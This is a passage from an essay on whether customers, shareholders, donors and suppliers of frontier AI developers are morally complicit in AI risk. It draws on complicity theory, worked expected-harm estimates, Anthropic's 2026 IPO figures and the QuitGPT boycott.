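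Defenders of the causal view have a better answer when several people's acts are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment. None of the shots was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's shot caused his death. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* argues that Kutz oversimplifies the relation between causing something and making a difference to it. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks that causal theories can handle the standard cases, though he allows for some genuine complicity beyond them.

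This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. A developer normally uses the chips it buys, the fees it collects and the work its staff do, so most of its helpers contribute causally. The harder question is usually how much a contribution counts when others would have supplied the same thing.

### How can we compare different helpers?

Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. Their book grew out of a question from a young soldier in a poor, war-torn country, who asked Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

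In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that helps, or could help, to cause it. People who carry out a wrong together are guilty of more than complicity. Someone who forgives a wrong that is wholly in the past may be guilty of less, because forgiveness can no longer contribute to it. Lepora and Goodin hold that a helper who knowingly contributes is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims.

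They say that a helper's blame depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, they combine these as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

To be responsible, and so open to blame, a helper must act voluntarily, know that she is contributing, and know that what she is contributing to is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame for it. But ignorance isn't always an excuse. Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they could and should have known, meaning facts within their reach and worth the effort of finding out.

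Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong scores 100 for badness and a fully responsible helper scores 0.01 for contribution. Her blame is 1. If she also scores 5 for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, her blame rises to 6. If someone forced her to help, it falls to 0.

Badness here refers to the wrong, not to the person who commits it. In one of Lepora and Goodin's cases, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, a well-meaning AI developer under heavy competitive pressure might deserve only moderate blame for a very bad act. An investor who knowingly added to that pressure could then deserve more blame than the developer's staff.

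The formula is useful for sorting out the considerations, but not for calculating anyone's guilt. It doesn't multiply shared purpose by contribution, so someone who shares a wrongdoer's purpose but does nothing gets a positive score, though by Lepora and Goodin's own definition he isn't complicit. It also doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

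The most useful part of Lepora and Goodin's account for AI is its measure of contribution, especially what they call centrality. They consider every way the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which the helper's act is necessary. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only one supplier can deliver the chips a developer needs and a 40% chance that a second could deliver them too. The first supplier's centrality is 60%. A single subscriber's payment is necessary only if the developer's income would otherwise fall just short of a crucial target, which is unlikely, so her centrality is close to zero.

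Replaceability therefore matters more for Lepora and Goodin than for Gardner. A rifle dealer whose competitors were certain to make the same sale would have a centrality of zero. But few helpers can be certain that someone else would take their place. A back-up assassin is still potentially essential even if his partner kills the target, because the partner's gun might have jammed.

A helper's responsibility also depends on when the contribution comes and whether it can be undone. An act shortly before the wrong usually counts for more than a much earlier one, because after an early act other people's choices or chance events could still prevent the wrong. But an early act that nobody can undo may count for a lot. By this standard, publishing a model for anyone to download counts for more than offering it as an online service that the company can switch off.

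Helping a harmful enterprise can still be the right thing to do. Hugo Slim, reviewing Lepora and Goodin's book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort but also protected Jews from the Holocaust. Slim explains that Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity so that people notice early that they have "a case to answer". An investor in a frontier developer may well have a case to answer, but the investment may still be justified.

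### What if nobody deserves blame?

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong place to start. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she considers injustices that arise when many people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims. Her best-known example is the global clothing industry. A student who buys a cheap shirt takes part in a system that produces factories with locked fire exits, even though she didn't lock them and can't find out much about the people who made the shirt.

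Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to help change it. The responsibility is mainly forward-looking. It doesn't imply that the student did anything wrong by buying the shirt. She can't fulfil it alone, because only people acting together can change how an industry works. How much each person should do depends on her power, her privilege, her interest in change and her ability to organise with others. Young reserves ordinary blame for people such as factory owners who break the law.

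This model fits a saver whose pension fund holds Alphabet shares. It would be strange to accuse him of endangering humanity, but he could support a common rule on the pace of AI, or join other savers in asking the fund to press for one. Nvidia has far more power, so it would have to do far more. The model also fits a race, because joint action achieves much more than one participant's withdrawal.

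Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book that a forward-looking duty can't stay forward-looking forever. If the saver has a duty to act this year and does nothing, next year other people can reasonably blame him for having failed in it. Nussbaum seems to be right. Young's model can explain why somebody who has only just learned about the problem deserves no blame, but not why he should still escape blame if he goes on doing nothing.

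### Can one small contribution matter?

Many supporters of AI developers will say their contribution is too small to matter. This is the inefficacy objection. It denies that one person's act affects the harm, not that the harm is serious.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), invented a case to show what is wrong with the objection. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each presses a button a thousand times, and every press increases the victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. By the end of the day, every victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

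It is very hard to believe that the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. But this doesn't show how to identify the set. A subscriber belongs to both the set of people who pay for AI and the set of people who use electricity. We need a further reason to blame her for belonging to one set and not the other.

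Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that some of these small acts must make a difference. If a victim feels fine at the start and is in agony after a thousand presses, then some single press must change what he would say about his pain, though no torturer knows whether it will be his. Kagan makes the same argument about buying a chicken. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 prompts an order for 25 more.

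Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer builds another data hall for every 1,000 new customers, and that each hall does 1,000 units of expected harm. A customer who has no idea how many others have signed up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one whose order triggers the next hall. Her expected harm is

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 unit

which is the same as if each customer had directly caused one unit of harm. The size of the batch doesn't matter. With a batch of a million customers and a million units of harm, the chance is a thousand times smaller and the harm a thousand times larger, so the expected harm is still 1.

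In a 2019 paper on the inefficacy objection, Mark Budolfson replies that shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers keep spare stock, and producers respond to many things besides sales. These buffers can absorb one person's purchase, so the chance of triggering a change may be far smaller than 1 in n. If the customer knows that the developer has 400 new customers and will gain about 50 more before it decides, her chance of triggering another hall might be one in a million, which would reduce the expected harm to 0.001 units.

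But knowing more can also raise the expected harm. Suppose she knows that the number of other new customers will be between 975 and 1,025. Her chance of being decisive is then about 1 in 50, and the expected harm is about 20 units. If she knows nothing about the total, the expected harm goes back to 1 unit. Spare capacity alone makes the thresholds harder to locate, but it doesn't stop customers from having an effect on average. Budolfson's objection is strongest if the developer would build the hall almost regardless of sales, for instance because investors have already committed the money.

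The same calculation applies to benefits. If the developer is net beneficial and each new hall makes a catastrophe less likely, a customer has a small chance of triggering a large benefit. So even a small contribution may do good or harm, depending on whether the developer is net harmful.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help even if it makes no difference. In one example, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a tank that will supply a thousand thirsty people in a desert. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to anyone's thirst. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can still help as long as the thirsty might go without relief partly because too few people add water, but that another pint is superfluous if the tank is already full.

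The same test applies to helping a harmful project. If a developer might have to slow down because too few people buy its products, each purchase helps it keep going. If a rich parent company would cover all its costs anyway, one more purchase may not be needed. The test explains how a customer can contribute to the harm even if her purchase doesn't decide the outcome. It doesn't show how strong her reason to stop buying is, or whether that reason outweighs the benefit she gets from the product.

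### Can someone be complicit in a risk?

In Parfit's example and the bombing of Dresden, the victims have already been harmed. No AI catastrophe has happened, and perhaps none ever will. Nobody is complicit in one yet, so the charge has to be that supporters are complicit in exposing people to the risk of one.

That charge makes sense if exposing people to the risk is itself wrong. If a man lends his car to a drunk friend who gets home safely, he hasn't helped to kill anyone, but he has helped his friend to drive drunk. Even Gardner's theory allows for this, since the friend committed a wrong and the loan of the car contributed to it. Similarly, if a developer wrongs people by endangering them, it has already wronged them, and its helpers have already contributed to that wrong.

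Lepora and Goodin go further, arguing that we should judge every contribution by what the helper could reasonably have expected at the time, because morality is supposed to guide action. On their view, a catastrophe in 2035 would not make a chip sale in 2026 any worse.

Kutz reaches a similar conclusion with variations on a nineteenth-century American case. A judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law planned to kill a man named Ross. Someone had sent Ross a warning by telegram, and Tally telegraphed the operator to stop it from being delivered. Kutz imagines four endings:

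- Tally stops the warning, and the brothers kill Ross.
- Tally stops the warning, but the brothers shoot and miss.
- A break in the wire stops Tally's message, but the brothers kill Ross anyway.
- A break in the wire stops Tally's message, and Ross leaves town before they find him.

Tally does the same thing in every case, and the outcomes differ only by luck. Kutz argues that luck shouldn't excuse Tally, even in the last case, where there is no murder for him to be complicit in.

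However, Tally wanted Ross dead. Kutz himself says his cases have the accomplice's state of mind in common, and a person who pays for a chatbot doesn't want a catastrophe. So the Tally case shows that someone can be responsible before any harm happens, but not that foreseeing a risk makes someone as guilty as hoping for the harm. The man who lent his car is a closer comparison to the person who pays for a chatbot.

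A supporter's score also depends on how we measure the badness of a risk. If we enter human extinction in Lepora and Goodin's formula as 8.3 billion deaths, a fully responsible supporter who contributes a billionth of the total gets a score of 8.3, as if she had killed eight people. That treats a possible catastrophe as one that has already happened. If the developer instead adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability of extinction, as in the earlier invented calculation, it causes 16.6 million expected deaths. Her score is then 500 times smaller, about 0.017, which is still not trivial for one small contribution.

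### What if people reasonably disagree about the risk?

Many supporters doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, or think that their chosen developer makes one less likely. An informed person could hold either view.

An honest mistake can reduce blame. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that responsibility depends on whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable, not on whether the person actually foresaw or intended it. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Anyone who triggers it without knowing it exists isn't to blame. But someone who throws a stone at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks apply this standard to civilian AI systems that armies later use in war, and the reasoning carries over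 to other harms.

A large investor can hardly call the danger unforeseeable when Amodei has warned of it. She may still disagree with him, and if she has looked at the evidence carefully, her disagreement may excuse her even if she turns out to be wrong. She has less of an excuse if she avoided the evidence because she was making money. People with more at stake and more influence should investigate more. It is reasonable to expect a fund that is about to invest $1 billion to read the forecasts, but not a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework.

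An excuse also differs from a justification. According to the review of Mellema's book, people deciding whether to help want to know whether helping would be justified, not just whether others would forgive them afterwards. Disagreement is less reassuring for someone in that position. Suppose an investor puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but knows that equally well-informed people put it at 10%. If she gives them a one-in-five chance of being right, she should act as though the chance is about 2%, 20 times her own estimate.

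It is so uncertain whether any particular developer is net harmful that critics would be unfair to treat every supporter who disagrees with them as a willing accomplice. A supporter who is unsure can also work to reduce the danger while continuing to help. Trusilo and Danks argue that taking active steps to make a foreseeable harm less likely can reduce or even remove a person's responsibility for it.

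### What should we ask about a particular supporter?

The theories disagree about why helpers are responsible, but between them they point to five questions that apply equally to a chip company and a subscriber:

- Did the supporter know, or could and should they have known, that they were helping a developer that may be wronging people, and were they free to refuse?
- How large is their contribution, and how likely is it that the developer couldn't have continued at the same pace without it?
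- Would someone else have provided the same thing, how soon, and did the supporter act in order to keep out someone worse?
- Do they want the developer to win the race, or do they only want a useful product, a salary or a return on their money?
- What have they done to reduce the danger, and is there any sign that it worked?

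## Do customers, shareholders and donors contribute to the harm?

Customers, shareholders and donors give developers money or make it easier for them to raise it. Even if a developer is net harmful, its supporters add to the harm only if their support leads it to do more harm, or to do it sooner. Outsiders had little evidence about this until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public.

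### What does a subscription pay for?

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month. It mainly lets people ask smarter models more questions (Michigan Public, 2026). Part of the money covers the cost of answering those questions, and the rest can go towards research and the next model.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing, of which only $2.4 billion went on serving those customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion, by the site's estimate. Out of each dollar of revenue, 85 cents remained after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and payments to resellers. On those averages,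 a $20 payment leaves about $13 for everything else. A customer who uses Claude all day leaves less, and serving her may cost more than she pays.

Revenue also affects what investors will pay for a share of the company. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but grew by only about 45% in the third. In early October, prospective investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion. After Anthropic briefed them on its finances, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports. They may have had other reasons, but the slower growth probably contributed.

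Customers also supply data. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) tells people on the free version to delete the app "because your conversations still feed the machine". Developers can use conversations to learn where a model fails and which answers people prefer, though individuals can usually opt out of this use and business contracts normally forbid it. But free users also cost money. A reader of *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* asks whether leaving the free version would hurt OpenAI by worrying its investors or help it by saving computing power. For a single user, both effects are so small that it's hard to say which is larger.

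### Are developers short of money?

If a developer already has more money than it can use, another subscription shouldn't speed it up. Anthropic is close to this position, so it won't cancel a training run because some subscribers leave. It had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, before its public share sale, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

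However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Anthropic's cash at the end of June and the roughly $105 billion it raised in November would cover just over half of the amount due through 2030. The rest has to come from customers or from investors who expect there to be customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave at any time.

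If too many customers left, Anthropic would probably cut spending first on contracts it can cancel. It pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips and can back out from early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Giving up those chips would slow its research, but it would take 155 million subscriptions at $20 a month to cover that payment.

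In the short run, losing customers might not slow research at all. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it has, so when one leaves, the company can serve another who was waiting or give the chips to its researchers. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a lost subscription matters mainly if it leads the company to order less for later years, and the effect is probably smaller than the subscription's price would suggest.

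OpenAI has depended more on investors. Its reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion (discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). A ChatGPT subscriber that year paid for only a small part of what OpenAI spent, but her payment also gave investors evidence that people would pay.

### How does one subscriber compare with a large company?

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, or about one part in 340 million of that revenue. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes roughly 80% of the company's revenue to businesses, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

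| Customer | Payment per year | Equivalent number of $20 subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One subscriber | $240 | 1 |
| One office worker whose employer pays for Claude (not for programming) | under $900 on average | under 4 |
| A business just large enough for Anthropic to count it as a large customer | $100,000 | 417 |
| Each of the 250 or so largest businesses | at least $10 million | at least 41,667 |
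| Average of the five largest customers | about $2.2 billion | about 9.2 million |

The figure for office workers comes from Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. It means someone who chooses AI tools for a firm of 5,000 people may control up to $4.5 million a year, almost 19,000 times the price of a personal subscription. If she worries about the race, her decisions at work matter far more than her subscription at home.

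Large customers don't necessarily slow AI down when they leave. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Claude and then began pushing their staff to use in-house tools, so the spending moved to other AI projects. Some customers may speed up two developers at once. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and according to Mint, these probably include AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers.

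### What would it cost to cancel out a subscription?

A very small contribution can still do some expected harm, as the argument about thresholds showed. Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving and AI risk, has tried to put a price on it. He assumes that paying a frontier developer is harmful and asks how much a subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm. His model amounts to this formula:

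donation = subscription × A × B × C ÷ D

- A is how much an extra dollar of revenue adds to a developer's valuation. Dickens starts from $7, a typical ratio for a start-up in 2025. Anthropic's own ratio was about 36 that September, when investors valued it at $183 billion on annual revenue of $5 billion.
- B is how much an extra dollar of valuation adds to the developer's spending. He puts this at 5 to 20 cents, because growing companies tend to raise that fraction of their value from investors.
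- C is what it would cost to offset the harm of the whole industry. He thinks safety charities spend $30–100 million a year and would need 10 to 100 times as much, which gives a range from $300 million to $10 billion.
- D is what frontier developers will spend in 2026. He uses $66 billion, though the funding figures he lists imply about $84 billion.

Suppose each dollar of revenue adds $7 to the developer's valuation, and each dollar of valuation adds 10 cents to its spending. A $20 subscription payment then adds $140 to the valuation and $14 to the spending. If offsetting $66 billion of spending costs $6.6 billion, the subscriber owes $1.40, or 7 cents for each dollar of her subscription.

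Dickens's own calculation uses ranges instead of single values. The median is 6 cents per dollar, but the mean is 87 cents, or about $17 a month. Even if A is 36, B is 20 cents and C is $10 billion, the formula gives only $1.09, so a mean of 87 cents has to come largely from rare combinations of extreme values. Those cases matter for expected harm, but they are also the ones with the least evidence.

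The 2026 figures support some of his guesses. Anthropic went public at about 18 times its annual revenue, within his range of 7 to 36, and raised new money equal to about 7% of its valuation, within his range of 5–20%. His figure for industry spending looks much too low, since Anthropic alone had operating costs of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of the year. If the industry spends $150 billion, the 7 cents in the example falls to about 3 cents, unless a larger industry also costs more to offset.

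A bigger problem is that the model uses averages to estimate the effect of one more dollar. A company with $132 billion in the bank may spend nothing extra when its valuation rises. On the other hand, the model leaves out the subscription money, which the company can spend directly. Dickens admits that he has no real idea what it would cost to offset the industry's harm, and that money alone can't make AI safe. He also accepts that paying Anthropic might be good if it is the least dangerous developer, in which case there would be nothing to offset. He has decided to give a dollar for every dollar he spends on Claude.

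### Can a donation make up for the payment?

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, made a similar proposal in 2023. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, he planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and to give $240 each to GovAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought that OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but also that people who worry about AI would put themselves at a disadvantage if they refused to use it. He had no theory behind giving a dollar for each dollar spent and chose it only because it was an easy rule for people to agree on.

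This is a form of moral offsetting, which means paying for a good meant to cancel the expected harm of one's own act. A common objection is that a donor should give wherever the money does the most good, even if that is unrelated to the harm she is causing. Ladish accepts much of this, but replies that offsets make people notice the harm, and that a public commitment shows others that somebody cares enough to pay, which may help them act together.

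People also object that a good deed doesn't cancel a wrong. A man who pushes a stranger into a river can't make up for it by paying for a lifeguard somewhere else. But AI offsets avoid part of this objection, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone. If a subscription raises everyone's risk slightly and a donation lowers it by the same amount, nobody ends up in more danger than before. In that respect, the donation is like removing the carbon dioxide from one's own flight.

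The donation may not lower the risk by that much. Safety research may lack good ideas and experienced researchers more than money, and some safety work could make the race worse, as we saw earlier. A subscriber who offsets has to hope that a charity will undo the effect of her $20, whereas if she cancelled she would know that OpenAI had lost it.

One reader of Ladish's proposal questioned whether paying OpenAI does harm, suggesting that steady income from products might make the company less reckless by freeing it from investors who want quick results. That was possible in 2023, but OpenAI has kept looking for new investors even as its income has grown enormously.

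### Have boycotts of ChatGPT worked?

Some customers have stopped paying for ChatGPT over safety concerns. In May 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI. One customer explains in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* that they had trusted OpenAI partly because well-informed people with similar worries still worked there, a reason the departures removed. Another cancelled both because of the departures and because Claude had become available in Europe.

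The largest campaign, QuitGPT, began in early 2026 over political donations. Public records had revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Townhall, a conservative site, quotes the campaign's aim to "make CEOs think twice before they get in bed with Trump". The campaign also objected to the use of OpenAI's technology in immigration enforcement. Catastrophic risk was not the main issue, and a developer could have met these demands without slowing down.

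OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February brought many more people into the boycott. The organisers had first claimed 17,000 pledges, then 700,000 later that month. By March 2, they claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and soon afterwards 2.5 million. But the total included people who had only promised to leave or had shared the campaign on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

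In an interview called *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters and estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 people to cancel. Nobody has verified this independently. If that estimate is right, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or 0.1% of its annual revenue, which had reportedly reached $50 billion by October. The organisers also say they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so this figure is presumably the lost revenue multiplied by about 31, much like the first step in Dickens's model.

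The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a much larger boycott in which 10 million people leave, including 500,000 paying subscribers. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a year would be 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target. On these figures, a consumer boycott would need to be many times larger than QuitGPT for the lost payments to force OpenAI to change its plans.

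Bad publicity may have done more. The organisers say that people deleted the ChatGPT app almost seven times as often as usual right after the Pentagon agreement, and that Altman admitted to staff that he had handled it badly. OpenAI revised the agreement within days, but employees, journalists and civil liberties groups were also criticising it, so we can't tell how much the boycott contributed to the revision.

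Many of those who left went to Claude, which became much better known as a result. Switching helps if the aim is to reward a developer for refusing a contract, and it fits the idea of a race to the top. But it does little to slow the race, because the money moves from one frontier developer to another. A boycott of all generative AI, which Marcus has called for, would avoid this problem, but people would have to give up far more.

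### Do shareholders give a developer money?

Some shareholders give a developer money, but most buy their shares from other investors. Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion in November 2026. About $79.4 billion of this, before fees, went to Anthropic for newly issued shares, and $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering paid $8,300, of which about $8,100 on average went to Anthropic. The company received none of the roughly $9,700 that a buyer paid for 100 shares at the end of the first day's trading.

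The later buyer still has some effect. Investors pay more in an IPO or a private funding round if they expect to be able to resell their shares. A high share price also lets a company raise more money from each new share it sells, and helps it recruit staff it pays partly in shares. But one person's purchase barely moves the share price of a company worth over $1 trillion.

Even in the IPO, if an ordinary buyer had stayed out, another would almost certainly have bought the shares at the same price. Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale by about 19% and still sold them above its original price range.

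IPO buyers can't easily claim that they didn't know about the danger, because Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's business depends on AI helping to build its own successors, and that the company won't slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, however.

### Does it help to sell the shares, or to vote?

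When an investor sells shares for ethical reasons, someone else buys them. If enough investors sell, the share price should fall and the company should have to pay more to raise capital. But a lower price attracts buyers who don't share the sellers' concerns, so the fall tends to be small.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated that divestment changes a company's cost of capital too little to meaningfully affect its investment decisions. They also detected no effect when companies' ethical status changed. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign to divest from apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the share prices of the companies involved. Both studies concern large markets with many willing buyers, so they are weaker evidence about refusing to fund a new company that few other investors would support.

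Shareholders can also keep their shares and vote. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argue that voting achieves more than selling if most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does to others. In 2021, a small fund called Engine No. 1 held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares but won three board seats because much larger funds voted for its candidates. ExxonMobil has since expanded its production anyway, so winning a vote doesn't always change what a company does.

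At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders on most matters. The seven founders together control a special share with 50.1% of the voting power on those matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and four of them are enough to decide how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately chooses directors who are meant to form a majority of the board. This also means shareholders can't force the founders to develop faster.

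The founders of Alphabet and Meta have majority control too. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder, so a large pension fund has a better chance of influencing them. A saver with an index fund usually can't vote directly, but he can ask the fund how it votes on AI safety. Asking takes little effort and is more likely to achieve something than selling his few shares in Nvidia.

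### Which backers are hard to replace?

Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the IPO. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each; AMD, $2.5 billion; Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, $1 billion each; and TSMC, $500 million. These shares generally carry no votes. So many others wanted to invest that Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere.

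A developer would find it much harder to replace the computing power its suppliers provide. Over the next seven to ten years, Anthropic has to buy cloud computing worth about $114.5 billion from Google, $110 billion or more from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI relies even more heavily on one company, with close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 going to Microsoft. Chips and data centres are scarce, so a developer that lost one of these suppliers might wait a year or more for the same capacity.

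Much of the backers' money also comes back to them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to add up to $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon or Google could therefore slow Anthropic down by investing less, supplying less computing capacity or selling less access to Claude, but each would lose money by doing so.

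The size of an investment can be a misleading guide to the investor's centrality, as Lepora and Goodin measure it. TSMC made the smallest investment of the seven, but it may be the hardest to replace. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it could partly make up for losing one of them, but TSMC manufactures advanced chips for all four.

Withdrawing support from one developer wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, it could use the same chips to train Gemini. A supplier would do more good by attaching the same safety conditions to every large order, including its own, or by supporting a common rule. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that neither customers nor suppliers of computing power are currently in a position to act as a brake. The suppliers do have the power to slow development, but they earn more as AI grows.

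### Did early donors and investors make AI safer?

Early money can matter much more than later money, because a new organisation may have no other source of funding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly fund, granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. OpenAI has said that it received about $130 million in donations altogether, so this grant was almost a quarter of the total.

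Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI rather than from the research the grant would fund. It thought OpenAI could become extremely important and wanted a say in its approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy also disclosed in the grant announcement that he lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

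OpenAI did become extremely important, but it is doubtful that the influence was worth the price. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the formal power to replace the chief executive, but they couldn't keep him out when the staff and the company's main supplier of computing power opposed them.

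The grant money probably sped OpenAI up somewhat, though Microsoft invested more than 30 times as much two years later. The grant therefore looks like a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Its defenders can still point out that a board with no safety-minded directors might have done worse.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In 2021, he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tallinn hoped that investors like him would influence these companies and displace investors who didn't care about the danger. By 2023, he sounded less sure, saying that it was good to have a safety-focused company but that founding Anthropic was also a form of proliferation. The same year, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

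Another investor might have led the round if Tallinn hadn't. A year later, Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. But Bankman-Fried also said he was worried about AI risk, so Anthropic may have depended at first on people who shared its founders' fears. If ordinary investors would have taken another year or two to get interested, the $124 million that Tallinn and others put into the first round probably did more to bring Anthropic into the race, for better or worse, than the same amount invested in the IPO.

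The profits could eventually pay for a lot of safety work. Tallinn already gives large sums to AI safety. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth around $150 billion at the IPO price, and have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, or about $120 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety charities, it would be at least 12 times what Dickens thinks these charities spend in a year. But the pledges don't include a set amount for safety, and the growth that produces the money also leaves less time to spend it.

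## Do employees and outside safety researchers contribute to the harm?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the whole family. An older chemist tells him about a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory won't disappear if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples who would push the research harder.

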